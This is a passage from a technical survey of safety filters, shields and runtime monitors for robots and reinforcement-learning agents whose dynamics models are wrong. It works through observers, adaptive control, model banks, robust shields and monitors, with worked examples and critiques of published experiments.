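If the estimate starts with an error of size e₀ and b changes at a rate of at most r, the error at time t is at most

(e₀ − r/k)e^(−kt) + r/k.

The first term is the initial error, which dies away, and the second is a lasting error that arises because the estimate always lags behind a changing b.

In the cart test with k = 5 per second and σ = 0, the jump leaves the estimate wrong by 0.6 metres per second, an error that halves every 0.14 seconds. The cart crosses the line by about 8 centimetres, then returns to it. It would not have crossed if it had been at least 15 centimetres from the line when the push changed. This agrees with a theorem in the paper, which guarantees safety if k is greater than α, σ is at least r/k, and h is initially at least (e₀ − r/k)/(k − α).

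Alan and colleagues simulated a truck following another vehicle over hills that the truck's model left out. The estimate of b was initially wrong by 10 metres per second, and the lasting error was at most 1. With σ = 10, the truck stayed safe, but their equations imply that it hung back by about 40 metres. With σ = 1, it violated the constraint when it started at the edge of the safe set but not when it started about 11 metres inside. They also simulated a worst-case filter and two other observer designs, and all three were more cautious than necessary, at least at first. One of the observer designs, from *Robust Safe Control Synthesis with Disturbance Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2022), adds the whole error bound to the safety condition.

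A higher gain shortens the dangerous interval, but actuator delay limits how high the gain can be. For a truck with a delay of 0.8 seconds, Alan and colleagues chose k = 0.55 per second. This required a σ of 1.96 metres per second, which adds roughly 8 metres to the following distance when the estimate is accurate. If the delay exceeds about 3.1 seconds, no combination of k and α is stable. With the chosen settings, the truck stayed safe in a simulation that used recorded road slopes and lead-vehicle speeds, even when the lead vehicle braked hard on a steep descent.

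Observers can represent slopes, winds and drag without a formula for any of them, but they need a limit on how fast the disturbance changes. Wang, Xiao and Zhang (2025), in *Disturbance Rejection Control Barrier Functions*, object that wind gusts often have no such limit, and that engineers rarely know the bounds these methods require. The problem is worse when the command affects only a higher derivative of h, because the disturbance's rate of change can then enter the safety condition. *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2022), however, reports that its error bound is very conservative in most cases and should hold even if the assumed limits are somewhat too low, though this is a practical judgement and not part of the proof.

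Alan and colleagues leave errors in the modelled effect of the command to future work. Such an error changes as soon as the command does. If a motor delivers only 60 per cent of the commanded speed, the missing speed is zero while the motor is off and 0.4 metres per second as soon as the filter commands 1 metre per second. An observer whose estimate has settled at zero is therefore wrong when the filter intervenes.

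### L1 adaptive control and Simplex

L1 adaptive control estimates the effect of model error and disturbances quickly, but corrects for it more slowly. The controller predicts the machine's state with a model that includes the current estimate, then adjusts the estimate based on the difference between the predicted and measured states. A low-pass filter smooths the estimate before it affects the command. Raising the filter's bandwidth makes the correction act faster but leaves less tolerance for delay. *Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2020) derives conditions that the bandwidth and the adaptation rate must meet for its safety guarantee to hold.

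For the cart, very fast adaptation followed by a low-pass filter with a bandwidth of 5 per second gives the same estimate as an observer with k = 5, so the cart again crosses the line by about 8 centimetres before it returns.

This kind of control can also make the fallback in a Simplex system adaptive. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2013), in *L1Simplex*, observe that the original architecture handles software faults but stops working when physical damage changes the dynamics, because its safe set comes from the undamaged model. Their fallback keeps the damaged machine's state within a known distance of the state an ideal model would reach. The designer can then compute the safe set from the ideal model and shrink it by that distance.

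*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) extends L1Simplex. The system switches to the fallback at the edge of the safe set, as usual, but also when the estimated model error exceeds a threshold. The paper proves that this estimate equals the real model error after low-pass filtering, whatever commands the main controller sends, so a software fault cannot corrupt the estimate. According to *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo, 2021), L1Simplex covers linear model errors, and RSimplex also covers nonlinear ones.

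RSimplex's proof covers the interval before the estimate catches up, because the known distance includes the deviation during that interval. The designer must know in advance how large the model error can be after each failure, and failures must be at least a minimum time apart. The theory also excludes sensor and actuator failures, so it can cover the paper's example of a damaged wheel that adds friction to a cart with an inverted pendulum, but not a motor that loses strength. *SL1-Simplex* (2020) adds model learning for self-driving cars on unforeseen surfaces. When the car leaves its safe set or the estimated error exceeds a threshold, the fallback learns a new vehicle model from a short stretch of data and gives it to the L1 controller.

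### A bank of candidate models

Instead of adjusting one estimate, the computer can run many models in parallel and use those that best fit the latest data. Control engineers have used such banks since at least the 1990s. AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, apply the idea to safety filters. (LBA stands for look-back adaptive, and CBF for control barrier function.) At each step, the filter does the following:

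1. Every model in the bank predicts the current state from the previous state and command.
2. The computer measures each model's squared prediction error and adds up the errors over the last W steps.
3. It keeps the best model and any others whose total error is within a tolerance η of the best.
4. It chooses the command closest to the main controller's proposal that meets the barrier condition under every model it has kept.

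The filter normally uses a single model when η = 0, but with a large enough η it guards against every model in the bank and becomes a fixed worst-case design. The computer re-ranks all the models at every step, so none is permanently excluded. W steps after a change, data from before it no longer affect the ranking. AL-Sunni and colleagues contrast this with parameter sets that shrink and do not expand again.

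For the cart, suppose the bank contains pushes at intervals of 0.1 metres per second and the filter runs ten times a second with W = 5 and η = 0. After the push jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, the best model moves to 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 over five steps. The cart goes about 14 centimetres over the line and then returns. If the filter runs 50 times a second, the cart goes only about 3 centimetres over.

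A larger η could prevent the violation altogether, but it would make the cart rest 60 centimetres short of the line in normal operation. This is because the filter must keep every model with a push between 0.2 and 0.8 if the 0.8 model is to be in use before the change. An observer with σ = 0.6 would leave the same gap. Until new data arrive, only a margin that the engineer chose beforehand protects against a sudden change.

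A bank of models can represent any error that its author can simulate, including weak actuators and constants that enter the equations nonlinearly. But with ten values for each constant, five unknown constants need 100,000 models and eight need 100 million.

The safety proof requires at least one of the models in use to be no more optimistic than reality about the effect of every available command on h. For an unknown push, any model with a stronger push is enough. The condition is harder to meet for a weak motor. If the motor delivers 60 per cent of the commanded speed, a model with 50 per cent is pessimistic about commands away from the line but optimistic about commands towards it. A model that combines 50 per cent with a push of 0.1 is pessimistic about every command from −1 to 1. If the models in the bank differ only in motor strength, none meets the condition unless it matches the real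 motor exactly.

The proof also requires that some available command always meets the conditions. If the command affects h only after several steps, the change in dynamics must not leave the machine in a state that is unsafe under the new dynamics. A large enough η always keeps a suitable model if the bank contains one, but the theory gives no way to find that value except by using the whole bank. AL-Sunni and colleagues choose η by experiment.

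### Wind reversals and a hidden payload

AL-Sunni and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated quadrotor flying in a vertical plane. It had to descend through five gates, each 0.84 metres wide and placed alternately left and right of centre. A sideways wind reversed three times without warning, and an unknown payload added 30 per cent to the quadrotor's mass. The main controller flew straight for the goal, so only the safety filter steered round obstacles. They tested each method from the same 26 random starting points.

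The bank contained 11,341 combinations of wind, drag and payload, none of which matched the real conditions exactly. The filter ran 50 times a second with W = 5, so it looked back over a tenth of a second. A run counted as safe if the drone hit nothing, and as a success if it also reached the goal. The last column shows the sum of the squared changes that the filter made to the main controller's commands. This is averaged over the 13 starts from which all designs succeeded, leaving out designs that never succeeded from any start.

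| Design | Safe (%) | Success (%) | Total correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter given the true conditions | 100 | 100 | 47.2 |
| Model bank, η = 0 | 100 | 100 | 42.6 |
| Robust adaptive | 88 | 88 | 395.2 |
| L1 adaptive | 69 | 62 | 61.1 |
| Disturbance observer | 62 | 62 | 73.4 |
| Fixed robust | 100 | 0 | – |
| Uncorrected | 46 | 0 | – |

The bank did as well as a filter with perfect information. Every collision under the three adaptive alternatives followed a moment when no command met the filter's conditions. The bank also succeeded from all 26 starts with tolerances of η = 0.01 and η = 0.05, which kept tens of models in use. In a further test that added randomly altered courses, the median closest distance to an obstacle rose from 16.7 centimetres with η = 0 to 21.0 centimetres with η = 0.01 and 26.7 centimetres with η = 0.05.

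The ranking of the other designs is less certain. AL-Sunni and colleagues implemented all of them, and only the bank modelled the payload's effect on control. The other adaptive designs treated every error as an extra force. But a drone 30 per cent heavier gains only 77 per cent of the expected acceleration from each unit of thrust, so the extra force that would represent the payload changes with the thrust. They acknowledge that the experiment tests the complete designs under wind and payload together.

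The observer and the L1 design lacked a payload parameter, which is a more likely reason for the bank's advantage over them than slow adaptation to the wind. In a separate test of prediction accuracy, a bank of five models had persistently large errors. Extending it to 25 models that included the payload reduced them, but adding further parameters helped little. Slow adaptation probably isn't the cause, because both designs used low-pass filters with a bandwidth of 33 per second, which remove 95 per cent of a sudden error in about 0.09 seconds, slightly less than the bank's look-back time. A clearer comparison would let every design model the payload, or remove the payload from the task.

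The robust adaptive design was Cohen and Belta's version, whose theory assumes constant parameters, an assumption the wind reversals violated. It still failed in only 3 of 26 runs, though it made much larger corrections than the bank. The bank had no failures from the same starts, but if the two designs were equally reliable, a difference this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The fixed robust design's perfect safety record means little, because the drone climbed out of the arena within 0.35 seconds and never came back.

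The bank's own record is also limited to 26 runs, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate extends down to about 87 per cent. These runs do not demonstrate the theorem. With η = 0, the proof applies only if the best-fitting model is pessimistic enough, which a good fit to past motion does not ensure.

### Tests on a small drone and a model car

The team then flew a Crazyflie 2.1, a palm-sized quadrotor, past an upright cylinder while a fan blew it towards the obstacle. A motion-capture system measured the drone's position. The bank held 250,000 combinations of two horizontal forces, with W = 3 and η = 0. The drone never violated the constraint in eight flights to a goal with the adaptive filter, but did so in six of eight when the same filter used a fixed model. When it had to hover beside the cylinder, the drone crashed after about 8 seconds with the fixed model but hovered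 safely for more than twice as long with the adaptive filter.

In another test, the drone hovered with a weight swinging from a rope, so the disturbance kept changing. The adaptive filter kept the drone safe, and the team then cut the rope in flight to add an abrupt change. They could not repeat the cut with the fixed model because the drone had already violated the constraint with the weight attached.

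These flights show that the correction works on real hardware with good position measurements. But the bank was compared only with a fixed model, so the flights don't show that it is better than an observer. The bank also treated both the wind and the payload as extra forces, which an observer can estimate too.

The last tests used an F1TENTH car, a small-scale racing car, with a bank of 10,000 models of tyre stiffness and friction. A predictive controller used the best-fitting model to plan 20 steps ahead under barrier constraints. Friction enters the tyre equations nonlinearly, so the usual parameter adaptation methods do not apply. With the bank, the car completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres and five on rubber ones. With a fixed model, it left its intended path and crashed on both. The team had identified the fixed model on rubber tyres, so the crash on rubber suggests that it was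 already a poor model for driving at the limit of grip, and therefore a weak baseline for judging the bank.

The racing car also slid repeatedly, which gave the computer plenty of data about friction. An ordinary car rarely gets such data before an emergency. In the earlier wet-road example, the brakes respond normally until the filter commands a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared. An adaptive filter that learned the limit at that moment could only keep braking at that rate, which the car would do anyway, so the collision would be just as severe.

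## Shields for learning agents when the transition model is wrong

A shield's model is a table of probabilities for moves between states, rather than equations of motion that a computer can correct during operation. These probabilities determine which actions a learning agent may try. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and learns to favor those that earn rewards. If the model understates the risk of a dangerous action that earns high rewards, the agent will probably learn to choose it.

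The model can contain a wrong probability, omit a move that is possible in reality, or use one state for several real situations that behave differently.

### From probabilities to permitted actions

The calculation works backwards from the violations. Let pₙ(s) be the lowest achievable probability of a violation within n steps from state s. It is 1 if s is itself a violation. For every other state, p₀(s) = 0 and

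pₙ(s) = the minimum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a)·pₙ₋₁(s′).

Each pass through the table of states extends the lookahead by one step. An action's risk is the sum for that action. In the earlier car example, holding speed led with probability 0.1 to a band of distances where even the safest driving crashed with probability 0.3, so the risk of holding speed was 0.03.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use a shield that permits an action if its risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5 per cent. If no action qualifies, the shield permits the safest one and any other whose risk is within 1 percentage point of the safest action's.

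The shield applies this limit to each decision separately, without counting the risks the agent has already taken. If the car faces the same choice 20 times and holds speed every time, its total crash risk is 46 per cent, even though each decision was within the limit and every number in the table was correct.

The lookahead can also be too short. Brorholt and colleagues varied its length in five simulated environments, using shields that learned their probabilities during training, and the length had a large effect on safety in two of them. In "crossroads", the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives a higher reward but can lead to an unsafe state. In "gravity", the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that it must not fall into.

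| Lookahead (steps) | Unsafe episodes, crossroads (%) | Unsafe episodes, gravity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1 | 47.1 |
| 25 | 40.1 | 21.5 |
| 75 | 40.1 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

Most of the risk on the dangerous road probably lay near its end. If the risk had been the same at every step, the cumulative risk would have passed 5 per cent after about ten steps, and a shield looking 25 steps ahead would have blocked the road.

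### Wrong probabilities over many steps

For a single decision, the error in the computed risk is proportional to the error in the probability. If holding speed leads to the dangerous band with probability 0.2 instead of the model's 0.1, its risk is 0.06 instead of 0.03, and the shield permits an action it should block.

Small errors add up over a long run. A crash risk of 0.0001 per step gives a 9.5 per cent chance of a crash over 1,000 steps, since 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095. With a risk of 0.001 per step, the chance is 63 per cent. Telling such small risks apart also takes a lot of data. An engineer needs about 3,000 samples without a crash to rule out a risk of 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence, and about 30,000 to rule out 0.0001.

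*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound on how fast such errors grow. Let η be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next state, for any state and action. If the real system and the model run side by side under the same policy, they diverge at each step with probability at most η. The chance that they have diverged within T steps is therefore at most Tη, and their crash probabilities can differ by no more than that. In the crash example, η is 0.0009, so the bound over 1,000 steps is 90 percentage points, while the actual difference is 54. The bound is proportional to the model error, as in graceful degradation, but over a long enough run it reaches 100 per cent and no longer restricts how far the two probabilities can differ.

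### A move that the model leaves out

Some shields guarantee that violations are impossible, not just unlikely. They need only the transition graph, which lists the possible moves, and they permit an action only if the agent can avoid every violation afterwards, whichever of those moves occur. The guarantee holds even if the transition probabilities are wrong, but not if the graph omits a move that can happen.

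Suppose that in the graph, a car that brakes far from the obstacle always slows down, but on the real road black ice carries it into the obstacle once in every 10,000 steps. The crash probability is zero according to the proof, but over 1,000 steps on the real road it is 9.5 per cent. The proof covers only runs made up of listed moves, so it also doesn't establish where an unlisted move might leave the car, or whether any safe action remains there.

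More data cannot fully solve this problem because, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out, sampling alone never proves that a transition is impossible. If 10,000 samples contain no crash, an engineer can rule out crash probabilities above about 0.0003 per step with 95 per cent confidence. But a probability of 0.0003 per step still gives a 26 per cent chance of a crash over 1,000 steps.

A common workaround is to assume that every possible move has at least some minimum probability. If the moves already observed must have a combined probability above 1 minus that minimum, no other move is possible. With a single observed outcome, establishing this takes about 370 samples of one action in one state for a minimum of 0.01, and about 37,000 for a minimum of 0.0001. The engineer has to supply the minimum, and if ice affects the agent less often than assumed, the samples can still miss it.

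### Situations merged into one state

The car's model has no variable for whether the road is wet. Suppose holding speed leads to the dangerous band with probability 0.05 on a dry road and 0.55 on a wet one, and that 90% of the data come from dry roads. The average is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.1, which is the figure in the shield's table. The shield therefore calculates a risk of 0.03 and permits holding speed in all weather, although the risk on a wet road is 0.165, more than three times the limit.

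More data from the same mix of roads would only give a more precise estimate of 0.1, which is wrong for both surfaces. The errors also tend to occur at consecutive decisions, because a road that is wet at one decision is usually still wet at the next.

A shield may safely merge states only if the differences between them don't affect safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require merged states to have the same safety labels, the same available actions and the same possible probabilities of moving to every other merged state. One of their test tasks, a version of a media-streaming problem, meets this condition. The amount of data in the buffer affects the agent's reward but not its safety, so the shield can ignore it and work with 2,222 states instead of 44,440. The error here is in the transition probabilities of a correctly identified state, unlike a perception error, which can put the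 agent in the wrong state even when the model is correct.

### Ranges instead of single probabilities

An interval model gives each probability a range, so the designer has to decide which end of the range the shield should use. In an example from Brorholt and colleagues, an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10 and 30 per cent, and the limit is 20 per cent. A pessimistic shield uses the 30 per cent and blocks the action, which is needlessly strict if the true risk is 12 per cent. An optimistic shield uses the 10 per cent and allows the action, which violates the limit if the true risk is 28 per cent.

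More data narrows the range. Suppose the car has held speed 100 times and entered the dangerous band 10 times. A standard 95 per cent interval for the probability of entering the band is 0.049 to 0.176, so the action's risk is between 0.015 and 0.053. A pessimistic shield with a limit of 0.05 blocks the action because the upper figure is slightly over the limit. If the car has entered the band 100 times in 1,000 trials, the highest plausible risk is 0.036, and both shields permit the action.

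Pessimism also adds up over many steps. If a crash is possible but has never occurred in 10,000 samples, a pessimistic shield must allow for a crash probability of 0.0003 at every step. Over 1,000 steps, this adds up to a crash probability of about 26 per cent, far above a limit of 5 per cent. To get below the limit, the engineer would need about 58,000 crash-free samples for each action the agent might use along the way.

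All the ranges in the model must also be correct at the same time. For 95 per cent confidence in a whole model with 1,040 states, two actions and an unknown graph, each range needs far higher confidence than 95 per cent. This makes the upper limit on the probability of a crash that has never occurred about five times as high as it would be if only that one range had to be correct, so the engineer needs about five times as many samples to bring it back down.

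### What the robust shield guarantees

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a game in which the agent chooses actions and an adversary chooses the probabilities within each range that make a violation most likely. Their shield also keeps a running budget for the risk of a violation, so the agent can't use the full limit again at every decision.

For example, the car might have a budget of 5 per cent and exactly the probabilities given earlier. In the dangerous band it needs at least 30 per cent, because even the safest driving there carries that risk. Holding speed leads there with probability 0.1, so the shield sets aside 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for that outcome. The remaining 0.02 covers the harmless outcome, which has probability 0.9, so a car that ends up in the harmless band continues with a budget of 0.02/0.9, or about 2.2 per cent. If it faces the same choice again, it can no longer hold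 speed with certainty, since that requires 3 per cent. If braking carries no risk, the agent may still choose at random, holding speed with a probability of up to 0.74 and braking otherwise. When the probabilities are uncertain, the shield does the same calculation with the worst values in their ranges.

The paper proves that an agent that obeys the shield always has a permitted way to continue, and that its total probability of a violation stays within the initial budget for every set of probabilities in the ranges. The guarantee therefore holds in the real environment if the ranges contain the true probabilities. The paper also proves that the shield is not much stricter than necessary. For any policy that is safe for the whole model, some permitted policy earns nearly the same reward. As the ranges narrow, this also becomes true for any policy that is safe in the real environment.

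The safety result requires that the safety-relevant states be finite in number and correctly merged, and that any violation of the safety rule show up within a finite time. The shield must also find a policy that meets the limit under the worst-case probabilities. To learn the probability ranges, the engineer must know either the transition graph or the minimum probability of a transition. The results about rewards need further conditions, including one on what can be inferred about the real states from the merged ones.

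At a 95 per cent confidence level, up to one data set in twenty may give ranges that miss at least one true transition probability. A shield built from such a data set has no guarantee on any run, and the designer cannot detect the problem from the data.

The researchers tested their robust shields on two versions each of three simulated tasks: media streaming, a grid with bombs to avoid, and Pacman. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state, and compared their shields with an earlier kind that uses the single most likely value of each probability. The robust shields met the required safety level whether or not the researchers supplied the graph. The single-value shields earned good rewards but often fell below that level with small and moderate samples, including in Pacman. In a version of Pacman with slippery movement, the smallest samples left the ranges so wide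 that no robust shield could meet the limit.

These results agree with the theorem, but they are a weak test of high reliability. Each safety figure came from 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. Even if all 15 episodes were safe, that would show with 95 per cent confidence only that more than about 82 per cent of episodes are safe. The media-streaming tasks also had a lenient requirement: the agent had to obey the safety rule with a probability of at least 50 per cent.

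The samples came from a simulator that could start in any state and try any action. That is hard to do with a real car, because it would mean trying every action thousands of times just before a collision. If the simulator is inaccurate, taking more samples only narrows the shield's ranges around the simulator's incorrect probabilities.

### Learning the probabilities during training

Brorholt and colleagues don't use such a simulator. Their agent starts each episode from the same state, and the computer counts how often each move follows each action. After every 1,000 episodes, it recalculates the probabilities and builds a new shield. Meanwhile, the agent learns which actions earn rewards, and 5 per cent of the time it tries a random action, which the shield may not allow.

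The researchers need these unshielded actions because a pessimistic shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would relax it. An action the agent has rarely tried has a wide range, so the shield blocks it, and the range stays wide. When the researchers confined exploration to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments. But allowing unshielded actions makes the shield's protection incomplete during training. Over 100 steps, the agent has a more than 99 per cent chance of taking at least one random unshielded action.

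Besides crossroads and gravity, the environments were an aircraft that must avoid another plane, an ant that must get past a predator, and a field of sinkholes. The team compared three ways to estimate the probabilities. The first gives single values, the second gives ranges with a statistical guarantee, and the third starts with assumed ranges and updates them as data arrive, without such a guarantee. Their standard method combined the third with a pessimistic shield. The second needs more data, and its ranges sometimes stayed too wide to be useful.

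The team ran each configuration 100 times. In most environments, the standard method led to about as many violations during training as a shield given the true probabilities. After training in the gravity environment, 99.2 per cent of episodes were unsafe without a shield, 4.5 per cent with the true-model shield and 3.9 per cent with the learned one. The learned shield was more cautious there, and its agent earned less than half the reward of the agent with the true-model shield.

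In the aircraft environment, 8.3 per cent of episodes were still unsafe after training, despite the 5 per cent limit. The other plane moves at random, so its behaviour takes a lot of data to learn, and the shield often found no action within the limit and permitted the least risky ones instead. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent found an imperfect route early and used it often. The ranges along that route narrowed, so it looked safer than routes the agent had barely tried, and the pessimistic shield kept the agent on it. More frequent shield updates did not help, as 12.9 per cent of episodes were unsafe with a new shield every 250 episodes, compared with 7.0 per cent with one every 2,000. In the gravity environment, the more frequent updates had the better result, with 0.0 per cent of episodes unsafe at 250 and 8.2 per cent at 2,000.

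The method requires the transition graph in advance. The paper describes this as much more realistic than knowing the probabilities, which is fair for a board game or a grid. It is less realistic for a car, because the graph would have to include the effects of hazards such as black ice. The method also assumes that the environment never changes, so it never discards old counts. If a move had a probability of 0.1 over 10,000 trials and the probability then rose to 0.5, the overall average after another 1,000 trials would be only about 0.14. Parameter ranges that can only shrink cause a similar problem in adaptive barrier filters.

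### Inferring hidden parameters

If the model leaves out a feature such as friction, the agent may be able to infer it from how the machine responds. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) built a filter that does this, which they call a shield although it works on continuous states. A neural network learns a set of functions beforehand, and the filter predicts the machine's motion as a weighted sum of them. During operation, the computer fits the weights to recent movements, so a slippery floor gives different weights from a rough one.

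When the robot nears a hazard, the filter samples several actions from the agent's policy and predicts the next state for each. It uses an adaptive form of conformal prediction to calculate a margin from recent prediction errors, subtracts that margin, and chooses among the actions that still look safe. If none do, it takes the one with the best safety score.

The paper bounds the long-run share of steps with a violation by

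δ + ε(1 − δ),

where δ is the probability that the prediction error exceeds its margin, and ε allows for steps on which the filter finds no safe action. The experiments aimed for δ = 0.02. If a safe action always exists, the bound allows 20 violations in every 1,000 steps. With ε = 0.1 it allows 118. The theorem doesn't supply a value for ε, so it gives no figure for a new environment until someone can show how often safe actions exist.

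Kwon and colleagues tested two simulated robots on four tasks: reaching a goal, pressing buttons, pushing an object and following a circle. They varied gravity, friction, mass, damping and inertia between episodes. These parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training. The hardest test used values outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5, and had more obstacles. The full method, which also trains the policy to avoid risky actions, consistently had few safety violations and performed the tasks well. Most of the six comparison methods broke the safety rules more often or performed the tasks worse, even though they received the true parameter values. The filter without that training also did well, but less consistently.

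The parameters stayed constant throughout each episode, so the tests don't show what happens if the floor becomes slippery halfway through. During the first 100 steps of an episode, the filter has little data about the new conditions and applies no conformal margin, because it is still collecting the errors needed to set one. All the tests were simulations, with three training runs per method. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if the data used to train the network cover extreme conditions poorly.

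### Repairing an assumption that has failed

Estimating probabilities on a fixed graph can't add a missing move. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, instead change the logical rules behind the shield. These rules form a specification that lists assumptions about the environment and guarantees the agent must meet. GR(1) is a restricted form of temporal logic for which a computer can build a shield efficiently.

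One test uses a mine pump. The pump must run after the water has risen too high, but it must stay off after methane has appeared, because running it could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both guarantees, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

The repair software checks the assumptions at every step. When one fails, it pauses the agent and learns a weaker assumption that fits what has just happened. It then checks whether any controller could still meet the guarantees. If none could, it weakens the guarantees as well and builds a new shield. For the mine, the new rule is to pump after high water only if there is no methane.

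This rule prevents the explosion but allows the water to stay high. Georgescu and colleagues also wanted high water to always drop eventually, which would be impossible if the methane never left. They therefore had to assume that the methane repeatedly disappears for at least two steps at a time. If that assumption fails, the mine can still flood.

In the tests, shields built from the original specification failed once the assumption was false, while the repaired shield met its guarantees in every evaluation. The score measured compliance with the repaired guarantees, which are weaker than the original ones. A fixed controller built from the repaired rules also complied every time, but earned a lower reward. The benefit of automatic repair is therefore that nobody has to know the right rules in advance.

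The second test used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine must return to the surface before its oxygen runs out. The original shield assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but below a certain level it fell twice as fast. The success rate was 0 per cent with the original shield and 100 per cent with the adaptive one. The adaptive shield kept the rule that oxygen must never run out and weakened only the requirements to reach divers at certain depths.

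Repair works only if the agent can survive the first violation. Suppose the submarine is 20 steps below the surface with 21 units of oxygen, and that the faster loss begins when 10 units are left. The first sign of trouble is a drop from 10 units to 8, which leaves the submarine eight steps from the surface and needing 16 units to get there. By the theorem, the agent gets a new specification that it can satisfy from its current state, but here that specification would have to drop the oxygen guarantee. The corrected oxygen model could help only in later games.

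## Detecting that the model no longer holds

A system has to detect that its model is wrong before it can adapt or repair the model. A monitor does this by predicting the machine's motion from the model and comparing the prediction with measurements. When the two differ by too much, the monitor stops relying on the certificate and switches to the fallback, even if the state is still well inside the computed safe set.

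A filter that checks only h cannot detect that its model no longer holds. When the cart is 60 centimetres from its line, h is 0.6 whatever the slope of the rail. Only the cart's motion reveals the slope. If the model predicts that the cart will stand still but it rolls 12 centimetres in a tenth of a second, something is pushing it at 1.2 metres per second, which is more than its motor can resist.

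### Confidence in a disturbance bound

Fisac and colleagues added a monitor of this kind to their reachability filter. The computer measures the disturbance at the current state by subtracting the acceleration that the model predicts from the measured acceleration. A Gaussian process uses these measurements to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the disturbance at every state. The disturbance bounds are the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. If the Gaussian process describes the disturbance well, this range contains the true disturbance with 95 per cent probability at any one state. The reachability calculation uses these bounds to compute the value function V and the safe policy.

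That calculation can take seconds or minutes, so the filter has to fly on an old bound while new data arrive. In the meantime, the computer updates only the Gaussian process and works out how probable it now is that the old bound is correct. If the new data give the disturbance a mean m and a standard deviation s, this probability is

λ = Φ((upper limit − m)/s) − Φ((lower limit − m)/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

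Suppose the old data gave a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second squared, giving a bound of ±0.98. If new measurements shift the mean to 0.6 and the standard deviation stays the same, λ falls from 95 to 78 per cent. If the mean shifts to 1.0, λ falls to 48 per cent. With a threshold of 70 per cent, the fallback acts only in the second case. A threshold just below 95 per cent would trigger the fallback at small deviations, while a low threshold would let the machine continue for longer under a bound that may be wrong.

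This λ concerns only the current state, so its guarantee is local. While λ is above the threshold, the probability that the safe policy would keep V from falling at that moment is at least the threshold. A machine could pass this test at every step and still be heading for a region where no action can keep it safe.

Fisac and colleagues also derive a global guarantee from their result that a bound need only be correct along one level of V. The computer would calculate the probability that such a level exists between the edge of the safe set and the current state, and switch to the fallback when this probability fell to a threshold. The machine would then stay safe forever with at least the threshold probability. But the calculation needs the joint probability that the bound is correct at many points, and the numerical methods of the time could handle only about 25. The team therefore flew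 with the local version, which they describe as a useful heuristic.

### The quadrotor flights

The experiments used quadrotors that had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres while a learning algorithm tuned the controller for vertical flight. A motion-capture system measured the quadrotors' position.

In the first flight, the learning controller started with all its weights at zero, so it commanded no thrust and the drone fell. The filter assumed a disturbance of at most ±1.5 metres per second squared everywhere. When the drone reached the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust, and the drone stopped just above the floor. The fallback kept intervening for some time, which slowed the learning. After about 40 seconds the learning controller could make the drone climb, and after about 60 the drone was roughly following its target path, which alternated between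 heights of 1.5 and 0.1 metres. The drone never crashed, but the monitor was switched off, so this flight is evidence only for the safe set and the fallback.

The second flight began with the same bound but replaced it with learned ones. The first learned bound, based on 10 seconds of data, was too narrow, which made the safe set too large. Soon after the drone started using this bound, the measured disturbance repeatedly came close to its limits. Confidence fell, and the fallback kept the drone away from the floor several times. A new bound based on 20 seconds of data ended these interventions. The monitor had detected an error in the learning process, since neither the drone nor the room had changed.

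For the third test, the team used a lighter quadrotor and a fixed bound of ±2 metres per second squared. About 45 seconds into the flight, they switched on a fan on the floor, aimed sideways and slightly upwards at the drone. Without the monitor, the drone followed its path down into the airflow and hit the ground repeatedly. When the monitor was running, it detected the discrepancy near the floor, and the drone climbed and stayed out of the airflow for the rest of the flight.

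The contrast is clear, but the test suited the method. The fan's effect grew towards the floor, so the drone met a weak disturbance before a dangerous one, and the air above still matched the model. If the same force had appeared everywhere at once, the drone would have had no unaffected region to retreat to. The theorem does not cover a disturbance that starts in mid-flight, so the monitor's success here is only an experimental result.

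### Monitors derived from a proof

Fisac and colleagues monitor only the disturbance. When a model has many conditions, an engineer writing the checks by hand can miss one. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the checks from the model and its safety proof instead.

One example is a water tank that must not overflow. Let x be the amount of water, m the capacity and f the net inflow, which can be at most 1 litre per second in either direction. The controller runs at least once every ε seconds. The model is safe if the controller always chooses f ≤ (m − x)/ε, because the tank then cannot overflow before the next decision.

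Checking for an overflow would be useless, since by then the water is on the floor. ModelPlex starts instead from a logical formula stating that at least one run of the model leads from the previous measured state to the current one. A theorem prover turns this into plain arithmetic on the measurements and proves that the arithmetic implies the formula. For the tank, the arithmetic requires that the inflow was within its limits, that no more than ε seconds passed, that x was never negative, and that

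new x = old x + f × (time passed).

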